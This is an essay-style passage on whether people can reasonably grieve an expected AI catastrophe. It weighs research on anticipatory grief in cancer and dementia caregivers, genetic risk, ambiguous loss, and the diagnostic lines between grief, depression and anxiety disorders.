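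McCarroll and Yan do not say how likely a loss must be before it can be grieved. Their theory also explains more than grief. The standard examples of emotions about the future are hope, fear and anxiety, and vividly imagining a disaster can produce fear or anxiety along with sorrow. A closer look at the numbers may help to tell these emotions apart.

Suppose three colleagues each have a four-year-old daughter and think that an AI catastrophe, if it comes, will come within 15 years. Anna puts the chance at 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Ben puts it at 50 per cent, and Carla at 95 per cent, roughly Bloom's estimate.

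Anna is like a parent whose child is having an operation with a 5 per cent risk of death. The parent may be terrified in the waiting room, but she isn't grieving, and it would be odd to say she feels a twentieth of the grief she would feel if the child died. Fear can reasonably grow with the size of a risk, but grieving means treating something as gone, and at 5 per cent Anna has no reason to treat her daughter's adulthood that way. If she decided against a second child because of the risk, she could grieve over that, but that loss would already have happened.

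Grief fits Carla's case because she expects her daughter's life to end early about as firmly as many hospice families expect a death. She can be afraid as well. A prisoner who knows he will hang in the morning is still frightened.

Ben's case is the difficult one, and no exact percentage separates it from Carla's. He has as much reason to plan for his daughter's twenties as to give them up, and he can't do both at once. He may grieve on Tuesday after reading a bad forecast and spend Saturday looking at secondary schools. It seems wrong to insist that what he felt on Tuesday was really fear, but also wrong to say that he has been grieving all week.

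The percentage someone states is also a poor guide to how far they have absorbed a loss. Ratcliffe and colleagues distinguish between accepting that a person is dead and absorbing it into one's habits and expectations. Their example is the writer Joan Didion, who knew that her husband had died but couldn't give away his shoes, because he would need them if he came back. Carla may sincerely say 95 per cent and still pay into a pension that matures in 2060. If so, she has not absorbed the loss, and she may be grieving less than Ben.

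Lindemann's soldiers' wives appear to count against the view that grief requires a high probability of loss. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War and about 400,000 of them died, or one in 40, so the average wife faced a lower risk than Anna does. But infantrymen and bomber crews were in far more danger than average, and frightened wives were unlikely to consult casualty rates, so the women Lindemann saw may have thought their husbands' deaths quite probable. They had also already lost their husbands' company, whether or not the men survived, and Anna has suffered no comparable loss.

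### Genetic risk and missing relatives

Families with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder that usually begins in middle age, live with similar odds. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation. A blood test can show whether a person has it, and anyone with the full mutation will almost certainly develop the disease if she lives long enough. A healthy woman of 25 can therefore be in Ben's position before the test and, if it is positive, more certain than Carla after it. Her first symptoms may be 20 years away, but she has already lost the old age she had hoped for, and it would be hard to tell her that she has nothing to grieve over yet.

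Her case refutes the first premise as the sceptic originally put it. But the sceptic can point out that something did happen to her at conception, and the test revealed it. AI forecasts reveal no such settled fact. Her brother, who has decided not to take the test, is a better comparison. Most people at risk of Huntington's make the same choice, and some live for decades without knowing. He may fear the disease, grieve on some days and hardly think about it on others.

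A woman with a harmful mutation in the BRCA1 gene has roughly a 70 per cent chance of developing breast cancer by the age of 80, and a raised risk of ovarian cancer. Some carriers have their breasts and ovaries removed while they are still healthy. A woman who does this at 36 can no longer conceive naturally, and that loss is certain even though she might never have had cancer. People who give up careers or families because of AI risk also suffer a certain loss, so their grief can be explained as ordinary grief.

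Relatives of missing people face another kind of uncertainty. Pauline Boss, an American family therapist, studied the families of airmen who had disappeared in the Vietnam War and coined the term "ambiguous loss" for cases where nobody can settle whether a loss is real or final. She described two forms. In the first, a person is physically absent but still present in the family's thoughts, as with a missing airman whose wife does not know whether she is a widow. In the second, the person is physically present but psychologically absent, as with a mother who has dementia and no longer recognises her son. Ratcliffe and Richardson note that the airman's wife does not know the facts, while the son may know all of them and still not know whether the mother he had is gone. They say people waver between hope and resignation in both forms.

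Boss attributed this wavering to the situation rather than to a failure to mourn properly. The situation gives people reasons both to hope and to give up. Her description fits Ben quite well.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The airman is already either alive or dead, and his wife's hopes can't change which. The future of AI is not yet settled, so Ben has a practical reason to resist resignation that she lacks. Her husband's absence has also changed her life, while Ben goes home each evening to a daughter who is well. And if her husband's remains are found, she will be able to bury him, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn of the loss.

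If people instead survived but permanently lost control of their future, the loss would be closer to the second form. Survivors might disagree for generations about whether what they valued in human life was gone, much as a family can disagree about whether their mother is still herself.

### Whether uncertainty makes grief worse

Two studies from China measured uncertainty and grief in the same people. In one, *The relationship between anticipatory grief and illness uncertainty among Chinese family caregivers*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2022) surveyed 254 relatives of patients with advanced lung cancer at a hospital in Shenyang. The caregivers completed questionnaires on anticipatory grief and illness uncertainty, meaning difficulty in making sense of the illness and predicting its course. The two scores had a correlation of 0.58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Roughly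 a third of the variation in grief scores was therefore shared with uncertainty scores.

The grief questionnaire covers a good deal besides grief, and its parts were not equally related to uncertainty.

| Part of the anticipatory grief questionnaire | Correlation with illness uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Irritability | 0.55 |
| Anxiety | 0.53 |
| Guilt | 0.51 |
| Anger | 0.50 |
| Grief | 0.47 |
| Reduced ability to carry out usual tasks | 0.45 |
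| Feelings of loss | 0.18 |

Caregivers who were more uncertain were more anxious and irritable but reported only slightly stronger feelings of loss, which gives the sceptic some support. Still, the items about grief itself had a correlation of 0.47, so anxiety is unlikely to account for the whole result.

The kind of uncertainty also mattered. Grief was most strongly linked (0.58) to ambiguity, which includes not being able to tell whether the patient is getting better or worse. It was not linked to unpredictability, which concerns how far the signs of illness and treatment match the outcome. People who follow AI may recognise the ambiguity, since experts can disagree about whether each new model or safety result is a good sign. But every patient in the study had stage III or IV lung cancer, so the caregivers were mostly uncertain about how and when things would get worse, whereas Anna and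 Ben do not know whether the loss will come at all.

In *Relationship between self-disclosure and anticipatory grief in patients with advanced lung cancer*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured preparatory grief in 316 patients in Wuxi. Patients who found it easier to talk to others about their distress had lower grief scores (a correlation of −0.72), and those who were more uncertain about their illness had higher ones (0.77). Unpredictability was also strongly correlated with grief (0.75), which was not the case among the caregivers in Shenyang. The two teams used different versions of the uncertainty questionnaire and different measures of grief, and patients may react differently from relatives, so neither result is a strong basis for conclusions.

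Zhang and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty mediates the link between talking and grief. Talking openly would help patients get information and support, which would reduce their uncertainty and in turn their grief. The model splits the total association of −0.72 into an indirect part through uncertainty of −0.35, about 49 per cent of the total, and a direct part of −0.36.

That figure does not show that uncertainty causes grief. Both studies were cross-sectional, with each person questioned only once, so neither could show which came first. Grief might instead increase uncertainty. A grieving wife may sleep badly, struggle to follow what the oncologist tells her and avoid asking questions because she dreads the answers. Symptoms might also increase both, since a patient with many symptoms has more to grieve over and more that he doesn't understand. In Wuxi, the patients with more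 symptoms had higher grief scores.

The mediation model can't show which way causation runs, because the researchers choose the direction of each effect before they do the calculation. The published correlations fit other arrangements equally well. If grief is the mediator instead, so that talking reduces grief and lower grief reduces uncertainty, the same calculation shows grief accounting for about 59 per cent of the link between talking and uncertainty.

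To learn whether uncertainty causes grief, researchers could give clearer information to a randomly chosen half of a group of families and compare the two halves later. Repeated surveys of the same people would be weaker evidence, but they could show whether uncertainty or grief changed first. Such surveys would also be feasible for studying grief over AI, because many people revise their expectations at about the same time, as some probably did after the warnings of September 2026. Researchers who had asked the same few hundred people about their estimates, fear and sense of loss that August and October would know more about Anna, Ben and Carla than they could learn from either cancer study.

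## What studies of terminal illness show about grieving in advance

Participants in the lung cancer studies in Shenyang and Wuxi answered questions only once. To learn whether grieving early eases later grief, researchers have to question the same relatives both before and after the death. If the hypothesis that grew out of Lindemann's remark is right, the relatives who grieve most during the illness should grieve least after the death.

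In *Do we need to change our understanding of anticipatory grief in caregivers?*, Nielsen, Neergaard and colleagues (2016) found that relatives who grieved heavily during the illness tended to have more trouble after the death rather than less. Relatives who felt unprepared for the death also tended to have more trouble.

Older research had seemed to favour the hypothesis. Patinadan, Tan-Ho and colleagues, in *Resolving Anticipatory Grief and Enhancing Dignity at the End of Life*, cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s that linked anticipation of a death to less depression and better adjustment afterwards. They also mention a rival explanation from 1974, that these families had more time to give up hope and to understand why the person was dying. If the widows of cancer patients do better than the widows of men killed in road accidents, the warning that a long illness gives may have helped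 them, even if none of them grieved beforehand.

Carreira, Ramos and colleagues (2026) still started from the hypothesis that anticipating a loss may reduce the suffering when it comes. They interviewed 15 caregivers in Portugal for *Anticipatory Grief Among Family Caregivers of Cancer Patients in Home Palliative Care*.

### Who develops complicated grief

The most informative test comes from Denmark, where a national register lists patients who get their medicines reimbursed because doctors expect them to live only weeks or months. Mette Kjærgaard Nielsen's dissertation *Facing bereavement* (2016) describes how her team used the register in 2012 to invite 9,512 patients to have their closest relative fill in a questionnaire. In all, 3,635 relatives (38 per cent) did. The team later wrote to the 2,420 respondents whose family member had died within six months of the study's start, and 2,125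 of them answered a second questionnaire six months after the death. Their mean age was 62 and 70 per cent were women, according to BMJ's *Shortcuts* (2017), which summarises the published results.

Before the death, about 15 per cent of these caregivers had severe grief, with symptoms such as yearning, bitterness and a feeling that life had no meaning. Six months after the death, 7.6 per cent had complicated grief (an older name for disabling grief that persists long after a death), and 12.1 per cent had moderate to severe symptoms of depression. Caregivers who had severe grief or depression before the death were more likely to have trouble afterwards.

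| Before the death | Later had complicated grief | Adjusted odds ratio | Later had depression | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe grief | 26% | 3.9 (2.4 to 6.1) | 33% | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.8) |
| Moderate to severe depressive symptoms | 28% | 5.6 (3.5 to 9.0) | 47% | 11.3 (7.7 to 16.5) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. Of every 100 caregivers with depressive symptoms before the death, 47 had them afterwards and 53 did not, so their odds were 47/53, or 0.89. Of every 100 without such symptoms before the death, 6 had them afterwards, so their odds were 6/94, or 0.064. Dividing 0.89 by 0.064 gives an odds ratio of about 14. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that both groups had the same odds.

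Depression was about eight times as common in one group as in the other (47 per cent against 6 per cent), even though the odds ratio is 14. The gap between these two measures grows as the outcome becomes more common. The adjusted odds ratio in the table is lower, at 11.3, because it accounts for other differences between the groups, such as education and whether the caregiver was married to the patient. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show the precision of each estimate.

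Of the caregivers with severe grief before the death, 26 per cent developed complicated grief, compared with 7.6 per cent of the whole cohort. Severe early grief is therefore a warning sign, but most people who have it do not develop complicated grief. The cohort figure includes the severe grievers. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about 4 per cent of the other caregivers developed complicated grief, and that they made up about half of all cases.

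The severe grievers had about six times as much complicated grief as other people. They should have had less if a loss brings a fixed amount of grief that a person can use up in advance, so these figures are evidence against that idea.

By the same criteria, the share of caregivers with severe grief symptoms fell from 15.1 per cent before the death to 8.4 per cent six months after it. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the team had to replace a question about moving on, which makes little sense while the patient is alive. Without that question, the figures are 11.6 and 7.7 per cent. The rest of the drop doesn't show that early grieving helped, since a death also ends months of nursing, broken sleep and watching someone suffer.

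### Whether early grief does the damage

Nielsen found that severe grief before a death predicted both complicated grief (an odds ratio of 5.4) and depression (2.5) afterward, even among the 1,708 caregivers without notable depressive symptoms before the death. Looking at this group separately matters because depressed caregivers are likely to score high on any measure of distress, both before and after the death. Severe grief before the death might cause the later problems, or it might only be a sign of who would have had them anyway.

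Other vulnerabilities may go back further. In *Grief symptoms and primary care use*, Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) matched the cohort to Danish health records. Of the caregivers whose grief stayed high for years, 17.8 per cent had received antidepressants in the six months before the study began, against 7.0 per cent of those whose grief stayed low. For sedatives the figures were 23.4 and 5.7 per cent. Many of the worst affected were already struggling when the study began, though the patient's illness may have been part of the reason.

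Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Longitudinal Trajectories of Grief Before and After Bereavement* by excluding anyone with a history of mental disorder. They followed 60 relatives of dying patients at a Beijing hospital and measured their grief every month. In nine of them, grief rose as the death approached. Six months after the death, psychiatrists who did not know how each person's grief had changed interviewed everyone. They diagnosed ten people with prolonged grief disorder, the current name for a condition much like complicated grief. The disorder was more common among those whose grief had risen, but with only nine people in that group, the evidence is tentative.

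None of this shows how a particular widow would have fared if she had grieved less beforehand. A woman who adored her husband will probably grieve more than most people both before and after his death, but grieving early may still have left her slightly better off than she would otherwise have been. Studies that compare her with other widows can't detect that. They do show that any benefit from early grieving is too small to outweigh whatever makes some people grieve heavily at both times.

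Longer follow-up of the Danish cohort supports the same conclusion. Three years after the death, 1,735 of the caregivers also answered a third questionnaire. In *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives*, Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) sorted these caregivers into five groups and used the registers to follow them until ten years after the death.

| Course of grief | Caregivers | Odds ratio for antidepressant use, years 3 to 10 |
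|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 670 | 1 (comparison group) |
| Moderate before the death, then falling | 526 | 1.04 |
| High before the death, then falling | 310 | 1.87 |
| Low before the death, peaking six months after | 122 | 2.46 |
| High throughout | 107 | 5.63 |

Nearly half of these people grieved noticeably before the death and less afterwards, which looks like the course Lindemann's followers had in mind. For the hypothesis to be true, however, they would have to do better than people who had grieved little in advance. Of the people who grieved little at first, 122 grieved a good deal afterwards, which is the risk described in the hypothesis, but more than five times as many had low grief throughout.

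The 526 people with moderate grief used about as many antidepressants in later years as those with low grief, and their death rate was not clearly higher. People whose grief stayed high died at nearly twice the rate of those whose grief stayed low. Moderate grief before a death therefore seems to have been fairly harmless in this cohort, at least when the death came within months.

### Grieving and being ready

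The original hypothesis conflated grief with preparedness, but a person can have one without the other. Most grief questionnaires measure suffering rather than preparedness. A man may weep every night and never ask his dying wife where she keeps the insurance papers, while his sister-in-law arranges everything and hardly weeps.

Nielsen's team measured preparedness with a single question about how prepared caregivers felt for their relative's possible death. About 13 per cent felt unprepared, and they were more likely to be depressed after the death (adjusted odds ratio 1.7).

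To see whether grief and preparedness have separate effects, researchers need to measure both in the same people. *The Relationship Between Pre-Loss Grief, Preparedness and Psychological Health Outcomes* (Schmidt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that did this with 299 relatives of people with cancer in Germany. The statistical models included grief, preparedness for the death, preparedness for caregiving, age and gender together, and produced a standardised coefficient for each. A coefficient of 0.4 for grief would mean that people one standard deviation higher on grief scored, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other factors held constant.

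Relatives with more grief tended to have more anxiety (coefficient 0.43), depression (0.39) and bodily symptoms such as pain (0.22), and to be less satisfied with life (about −0.2). Feeling prepared for the death was clearly associated only with having fewer bodily symptoms (−0.25). Feeling prepared for caregiving was not clearly associated with any of these outcomes, perhaps because 37 per cent of the relatives said the patient did not need their care.

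If preparedness were simply the absence of grief, it should have followed the same pattern in reverse, and it did not. But the survey has serious weaknesses. Nine in ten participants were women, more than half of the people who had agreed to take part dropped out, and everyone answered only once. Answers to the three questions about preparedness were not very consistent with each other, so the survey may have missed a real link between preparedness and depression.

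Some other evidence does link preparation to less distress. *Exploring the Role of Practical and Emotional Death Preparation* (2025) reports that among 171 caregivers of dying cancer patients in Korean palliative care wards, those with more practical preparation were less anxious and depressed. These patients were close to death, whereas the German survey included relatives of people at any stage of cancer. Preparation may matter more when death is near, although the two teams also asked different questions.

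*Transitions as experienced by persons in palliative care circumstances and their families* describes three dimensions of preparedness that Hebert and colleagues identified: having the information one needs, being emotionally ready to say goodbye, and having practical and financial matters in order. A person can be prepared in one of these ways but not the others.

*Practical and emotional preparation for death* reports that 57 per cent of 143 dementia caregivers felt very prepared practically and only 29 per cent emotionally. Formal end-of-life discussions with health professionals did not make caregivers feel more prepared.

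*'Regrets become a lasting source of pain'* (2025) concludes that existing evidence does not show which parts of preparation affect bereavement. The studies also do not prove that preparation helps at all. A calm person whose husband declines slowly and without much pain may feel prepared and recover well even if her preparations contributed nothing. The planned trial in *Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Cancer Caregivers* (2026) will test whether caregivers who feel better prepared after therapy grieve less after the death, but its researchers expect only about 50 participants to be bereaved within a year.

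### Grief that lasts for years

The Danish team excluded caregivers whose relative was still alive after six months, because it wanted to study people expecting an imminent death. People who expect an AI catastrophe in ten or fifteen years are more like the excluded caregivers. Dementia is a better comparison in this respect, because it often takes many years to kill.

*Anticipatory grief among caregivers of people living with dementia* (Rodriguez Colmenares, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 articles covering 4,580 caregivers. Six studies found that caregivers with more grief had more symptoms of depression. Grief also predicted depression up to two and a half years later, even after researchers adjusted for caregivers' initial depression, and it strengthened the effect of a heavy caregiving burden on depression. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and almost half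 of them questioned people only once.

Several studies found that people caring for someone in the late stages of dementia grieved more than those caring for someone in the early stages. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of grief, which they can use up in advance. Caregivers' grief probably grows because dementia keeps bringing new losses. A woman's husband may become unable to hold a conversation one year and stop recognizing her the next, and she may have become his nurse in between.

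Someone who grieves over AI usually has no such series of losses at home. Ben's daughter is as healthy this year as she was last year. His grief might fade without new losses, or each alarming announcement might renew it. Dementia studies can't show which is more likely, because the caregivers in them were responding to changes they saw every day.

For *Change of pre-loss grief in relatives of cancer patients* (2026), Schmidt, Treml and colleagues returned to the earlier German sample after a year and a half and found 52 people whose relative was still alive. Their average grief score had fallen from 3.45 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Most of the change was in emotional pain, which covers feelings such as terrible sadness. Longing for the past, the feeling that life would be empty without the person, and difficulty accepting the loss did not clearly fall.

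Participants with more grief at the start were more anxious a year and a half later, even after controlling for their initial anxiety (coefficient 0.34), but they were not clearly more depressed. Initial anxiety and depression did not predict later grief, which is some evidence that the grief was not just a by-product of them.

The team had also asked each relative how likely the patient was to die within five years, from 0 to 100 per cent, much as people in AI safety ask each other about the likelihood of catastrophe. The answers did not predict whether grief would rise or fall. With only 52 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, and some patients may have got better, which would explain the drop in sadness without any change in how people grieve. Still, the study suggests that the sharpest pain of a long-expected loss can ease while the sense of loss remains.

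### Whether support helps

If grieving before a loss does not reduce grief afterward, there is more reason to try to relieve it. *Effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for anticipatory grief in informal caregivers* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of trials with dementia caregivers.

| Time since the intervention | Studies | Difference in grief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
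| Less than 1 month | 6 | −0.57 standard deviations | −1.14 to 0.01 |
| 1 to 6 months | 3 | −0.76 standard deviations | −1.99 to 0.46 |
| 6 months or more | 2 | −0.41 points on the questionnaire | −0.62 to −0.20 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.57 standard deviations means that the average caregiver who received support grieved less than about 72 per cent of those who did not, which would be a useful benefit. But the interval just includes zero, so the result was not statistically significant and support may have had no effect. Results also varied widely among the six studies. The long-term result was significant, but it came from only two studies and is in a different unit, so the two results can't be compared to tell whether the benefit shrinks or grows with time. Fu and colleagues rated the evidence as low to very low in quality.

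Rodriguez Colmenares and colleagues describe a therapist-guided online writing programme that helped caregivers cope with the expected loss, though the benefit was gone five months later. Two other trials, one by telephone and one by video, used acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while they act on what they value. The telephone therapy improved acceptance of the loss six months later. In the video trial, grief fell among those who had the therapy, but not clearly more than in the comparison group.

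Support for dying patients has a somewhat better record. Patinadan and colleagues searched 13,718 articles and found ten rigorous randomised trials, eight of them with patients only, but none addressed anticipatory grief directly. In one American trial, 64 patients with advanced cancer had seven weekly sessions of therapy about meaning in their lives, while 56 had massages. The therapy group improved more in spiritual well-being and quality of life. In another trial, therapy for whole families reduced distress 13 months later, except in families the researchers classed as hostile.

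Someone grieving over AI could reasonably try such a therapy, and the risk seems small. The trials don't show how well it would work for grief over AI, because their participants were also dealing with illness and often with exhausting caregiving. Few of them could hope to prevent the loss, as an AI safety researcher can.

### When nobody is left to be bereaved

The studies of hospice families all assume that the relative will outlive the patient, but a sudden extinction would leave no survivors.

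An easier bereavement can't be a reason to grieve over extinction in advance, because nobody would survive to be bereaved. Carla, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent, expects AI to kill her and her daughter on the same day. Even if studies of cancer families had confirmed the original hypothesis, and every month of grief beforehand spared a mother two months afterwards, Carla would have no later grief to reduce.

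By the same argument, the most alarming Danish figure, 26 per cent, doesn't apply to extinction. Severe grief before a death can't lead to complicated grief afterwards if nobody survives, so it would be a mistake to tell AI researchers who mourn that a quarter of them will develop a grief disorder.

The remaining question is how grief affects people while they and everyone they love are still alive. The most relevant findings are those that don't depend on a death, such as the later depression of dementia caregivers and the later anxiety of the German relatives. They suggest that heavy grief does harm even before anyone dies. Part of that harm may come from nursing a sick person, which people who fear AI mostly don't have to do.

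Grief may also help people in the present in ways these questionnaires don't measure. The caregivers whom Carreira and colleagues interviewed described lives "on hold", but also finding meaning and purpose as they waited for the death. A father who grieves over what AI may do might take a job with shorter hours to be with his daughter, and be glad of it however things turn out. And few people grieve in order to get something in return. Even if the argument from extinction is right and grieving won't spare Carla anything later, that is no reason to think she is wrong to grieve.

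Some AI catastrophes would leave mourners. A pathogen might take months to kill everyone, and many people would bury their families first. If humanity survived but lost control of its future, billions of people might live with that loss for the rest of their lives. Grieving early could in principle help these mourners, but the evidence from terminal illness gives no reason to expect that it would.

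### What it would mean to be prepared

Preparedness may carry over to an expected AI catastrophe better than early grieving does, because it seems to go with less suffering even in people who will not survive the loss. *End-of-life preparedness and emotional suffering in patients and caregivers* (2026) reports that, in an international cohort, dying patients who felt fully prepared suffered less emotionally at the start of the study and at follow-up. These patients would not live to be bereaved, so any benefit came while they were alive. The link was even stronger among caregivers. As with the other studies of preparedness, patients who were in less pain or had calmer temperaments may have found it easier both to feel prepared and to avoid distress.

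Some of a dying patient's preparations don't make sense for someone who expects an AI catastrophe. *Experiences of death preparedness among family caregivers of terminal patients* (2026) describes readiness as the result of completing medical, psychosocial, spiritual and practical tasks. Many of the practical tasks, such as writing a will or planning a funeral, make sense only if other people survive. They are still worth doing, since Ben could die of something else, but they don't prepare him for extinction.

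Information about an AI catastrophe is also harder to come by. A hospice nurse can tell a family how breathing usually changes in the last days of life because she has seen it many times. Ben can learn what the main scenarios are and how uncertain the forecasts are, but more reading won't give him a description based on experience, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

The emotional and personal tasks apply best to an expected AI catastrophe. Ben can make up with his brother, tell his parents what they have meant to him, and take the trip he has promised his daughter and kept putting off. Bloom's wife did something similar when she wrote to their baby about giving her a good childhood. Judging by dementia caregivers, people seem to find these tasks the hardest, and talking to professionals may not make them much easier.

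Hospice families can prepare for a death they are almost sure will come. Ben thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, so his preparations also have to make sense if it never happens. Making up with his brother would do him little harm in that case, whereas emptying his pension could leave him poor at seventy. The Danish question, whether caregivers felt prepared that their relative *might* die, suits his position quite well because someone can be ready for a possibility without treating it as a fact. Ben could feel ready in that sense and still cry on Tuesdays, and never crying wouldn't show that a colleague was ready.

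## How this grief differs from depression and anxiety disorders

Crying can be a sign of depression as well as grief, and even close relatives may not know which it is. *Identifying and Managing Preparatory Grief and Depression at the End of Life* (Periyakoil and Hallenbeck, 2002) describes an 82-year-old man with advanced prostate cancer. His pain was under control, but he cried, ate little and was losing weight. One daughter thought he was finally coming to terms with dying, and the other thought he was depressed. Neither he nor his doctor was sure. He had counselling and started an antidepressant, his mood and energy improved, and he died peacefully a few weeks later.

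Because he had both treatments at once, his improvement doesn't show which daughter was right. A doctor who sees a tearful AI safety researcher has the same problem, and must also consider an anxiety disorder.

### What the diagnoses require

American psychiatrists mostly use the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM), whose current version, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. Many other countries use the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, and its handbook for clinicians, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*.

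| Diagnosis | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | Five of nine symptoms in the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest or pleasure | Five of ten symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest or pleasure; the extra symptom is hopelessness |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | Excessive, hard-to-control worry about several things on most days for six months, plus three of six symptoms such as restlessness, muscle tension and poor sleep | General apprehension, or excessive worry about several areas of everyday life, on most days for several months, plus similar symptoms |
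| Adjustment disorder | Within three months of a stressful event or situation, distress out of proportion to it or serious trouble functioning | Usually within a month of a stressful event or situation, preoccupation with it and failure to adapt |
| Prolonged grief disorder | A death at least 12 months ago, then longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, plus three of eight further symptoms | A death, then longing or preoccupation with intense emotional pain for at least six months |

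In both manuals, the symptoms must also cause serious distress or disrupt the person's life.

The nine DSM symptoms of depression are low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, changes in sleep, visible restlessness or slowness, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. BMJ Best Practice notes that they must represent a change from how the person functioned before. The last symptom needs careful interpretation in people who study human extinction, because their work involves thinking about death regularly. The DSM does not count a fear of dying by itself, and thinking about death for work presumably shouldn't count either.

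Grief over a future catastrophe cannot be diagnosed as prolonged grief disorder under either manual. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* (2025), an adult can receive the diagnosis only if someone close to them died at least a year ago. The ICD-11 criteria in *Prolonged Grief Disorder: Course, Diagnosis, Assessment, and Treatment* also require the death of a partner, parent, child or other loved one. A researcher could long every day for the future she had expected, feel that part of herself had died and find life meaningless without meeting the criteria.

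The requirement that someone has died is a substantive part of the diagnosis. Prigerson, Boelen and colleagues, in *Validation of the new DSM-5-TR criteria for prolonged grief disorder*, describe the condition as a disturbance of attachment that features yearning for the person who has died. The grief must also last longer than people in the mourner's society, culture or religion would expect. A clinician can compare a widow with other widows, but no society has norms for grieving over human extinction, and an expected catastrophe gives no date from which to count the required year. Falling outside the diagnosis doesn't make such grief harmless, since the Danish caregivers who grieved severely before a death couldn't have had the diagnosis either.

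Adjustment disorder is a better fit, because it requires a stressful event or situation but no death. A diagnosis of terminal cancer is largely a forecast, so a forecast of catastrophe may count as a stressor too, though it may seem a less obvious one than a divorce. Under the DSM, the symptoms should end within six months after the stressor and its consequences end, but the stressor could last a very long time for someone who goes on expecting a catastrophe. Clinicians also reserve the diagnosis for people whose symptoms don't meet the criteria for another disorder.

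A diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires worry about several things. Someone who worries only about AI doesn't obviously meet that requirement, even if they sleep badly, but they may meet it if AI also makes them worry about their job, children and savings.

### The dispute over bereavement

Under the DSM's fourth edition, clinicians did not normally diagnose major depression within two months of a loved one's death unless the mourner was suicidal or psychotic, felt worthless, had slowed down markedly or could hardly function. The American Psychiatric Association removed this "bereavement exclusion" in 2013.

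Supporters of the change saw no reason to treat death differently from other losses. A man whose wife had left him could be diagnosed with depression after two weeks, while a man with the same symptoms whose wife had died might have to wait two months. Supporters also worried that bereaved people would go without treatment because doctors mistook their depression for grief.

Critics, including the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman in 2012, warned of the opposite mistake, that doctors would label many normal mourners as ill and that people would take depression less seriously. A widower who is sad, sleepless, exhausted, without appetite and unable to concentrate two weeks after the funeral already has five symptoms of depression.

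Two follow-up studies support the critics. Mojtabai (2011) and Wakefield and Schmitz (2012) found that people whose depression had followed a bereavement were less likely to have another episode than other depressed people. Their risk was not clearly higher than that of people who had never been depressed. This suggests that they may not have had the same illness as other depressed people. But mildness may explain part of the difference, because the exclusion covered only milder cases. Mourners with the most serious signs could already receive a diagnosis.

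Under ICD-11, a clinician can diagnose depression in a mourner only if the symptoms have lasted at least a month and include something unusual in normal grief, such as suicidal thoughts or guilt unrelated to the person who died.

The old bereavement exclusion would not have applied to anyone grieving over AI, because it covered only deaths. Wakefield and colleagues argued in 2007 for extending it to other losses, such as divorce or unemployment. The DSM instead dropped the exclusion, though its current version includes a note on significant losses in general, including financial ruin and serious illness. Under the note, clinicians judge whether someone's sadness is a normal response. A clinician could treat grief over an expected catastrophe in the same way, but would first have to accept that an expected loss counts as a loss.

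### What grief usually leaves intact

In *Mourning and Melancholia*, written in 1915, Sigmund Freud drew the best-known contrast between grief and melancholia, which was roughly what doctors now call severe depression. He thought that mourners and melancholics both feel deep pain, lose interest in the world and withdraw from ordinary activity. In his view, mourners find the world poor and empty, but only melancholics see themselves that way and despise themselves.

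Periyakoil and Hallenbeck quote Freud's definition of mourning, under which people can mourn an abstraction that matters to them as a loved person would, such as their freedom, as well as someone who has died. Humanity's future could be such an abstraction. But Freud also thought that mourners slowly give up their attachment because they repeatedly find that what they loved is gone. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe has not had that experience, because the catastrophe has not happened.

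Periyakoil and Hallenbeck turned similar contrasts into advice for doctors. Grief tends to come in waves, which usually weaken over time. A wave may be set off by a new loss, such as no longer being able to walk, or by a favourite song. Between waves, grieving patients can still look forward to visits. They also keep some hope, though they may come to hope for a few comfortable months instead of a cure. Depressed patients feel low or empty nearly all the time and often get no comfort from company. Lasting feelings of worthlessness suggest depression, as does a persistent wish to die soon in a patient who has good pain relief and support.

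People can grieve intensely and still feel pleasure. In *Differentiating Grief and Depression in Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Periyakoil (2012) recalls a woman dying of cancer who grieved because she would not live to raise her young daughter. She still greatly enjoyed the doctor's visits, especially when they came with hot apple pie and vanilla ice cream. Periyakoil says crying, poor sleep and lost appetite don't help identify depression, because grieving patients have them too, and that hopelessness, worthlessness and loss of pleasure are better signs. About one in five seriously ill patients is probably depressed, and a patient can be depressed and grieving at once.

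Expecting a loss can spoil pleasure even in someone who isn't depressed. In his essay *On Transience*, Freud described a summer walk with a young poet who admired the countryside but could not enjoy it, because he kept thinking it would all perish. Freud thought the poet was having a foretaste of mourning. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe may feel the same sadness at a school concert, so a doctor would want to know whether she also fails to enjoy things that don't remind her of the future.

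Some of the hospice advice works differently for healthy people. Cancer makes patients thin and tired, which is one reason Periyakoil and Hallenbeck distrust physical signs. Those signs deserve more weight in an otherwise healthy 32-year-old who has lost eight kilos and can't get out of bed. The two doctors also suggest asking patients whether they feel better off than many people in similar situations. That question makes little sense to someone who thinks all of humanity is in the same situation.

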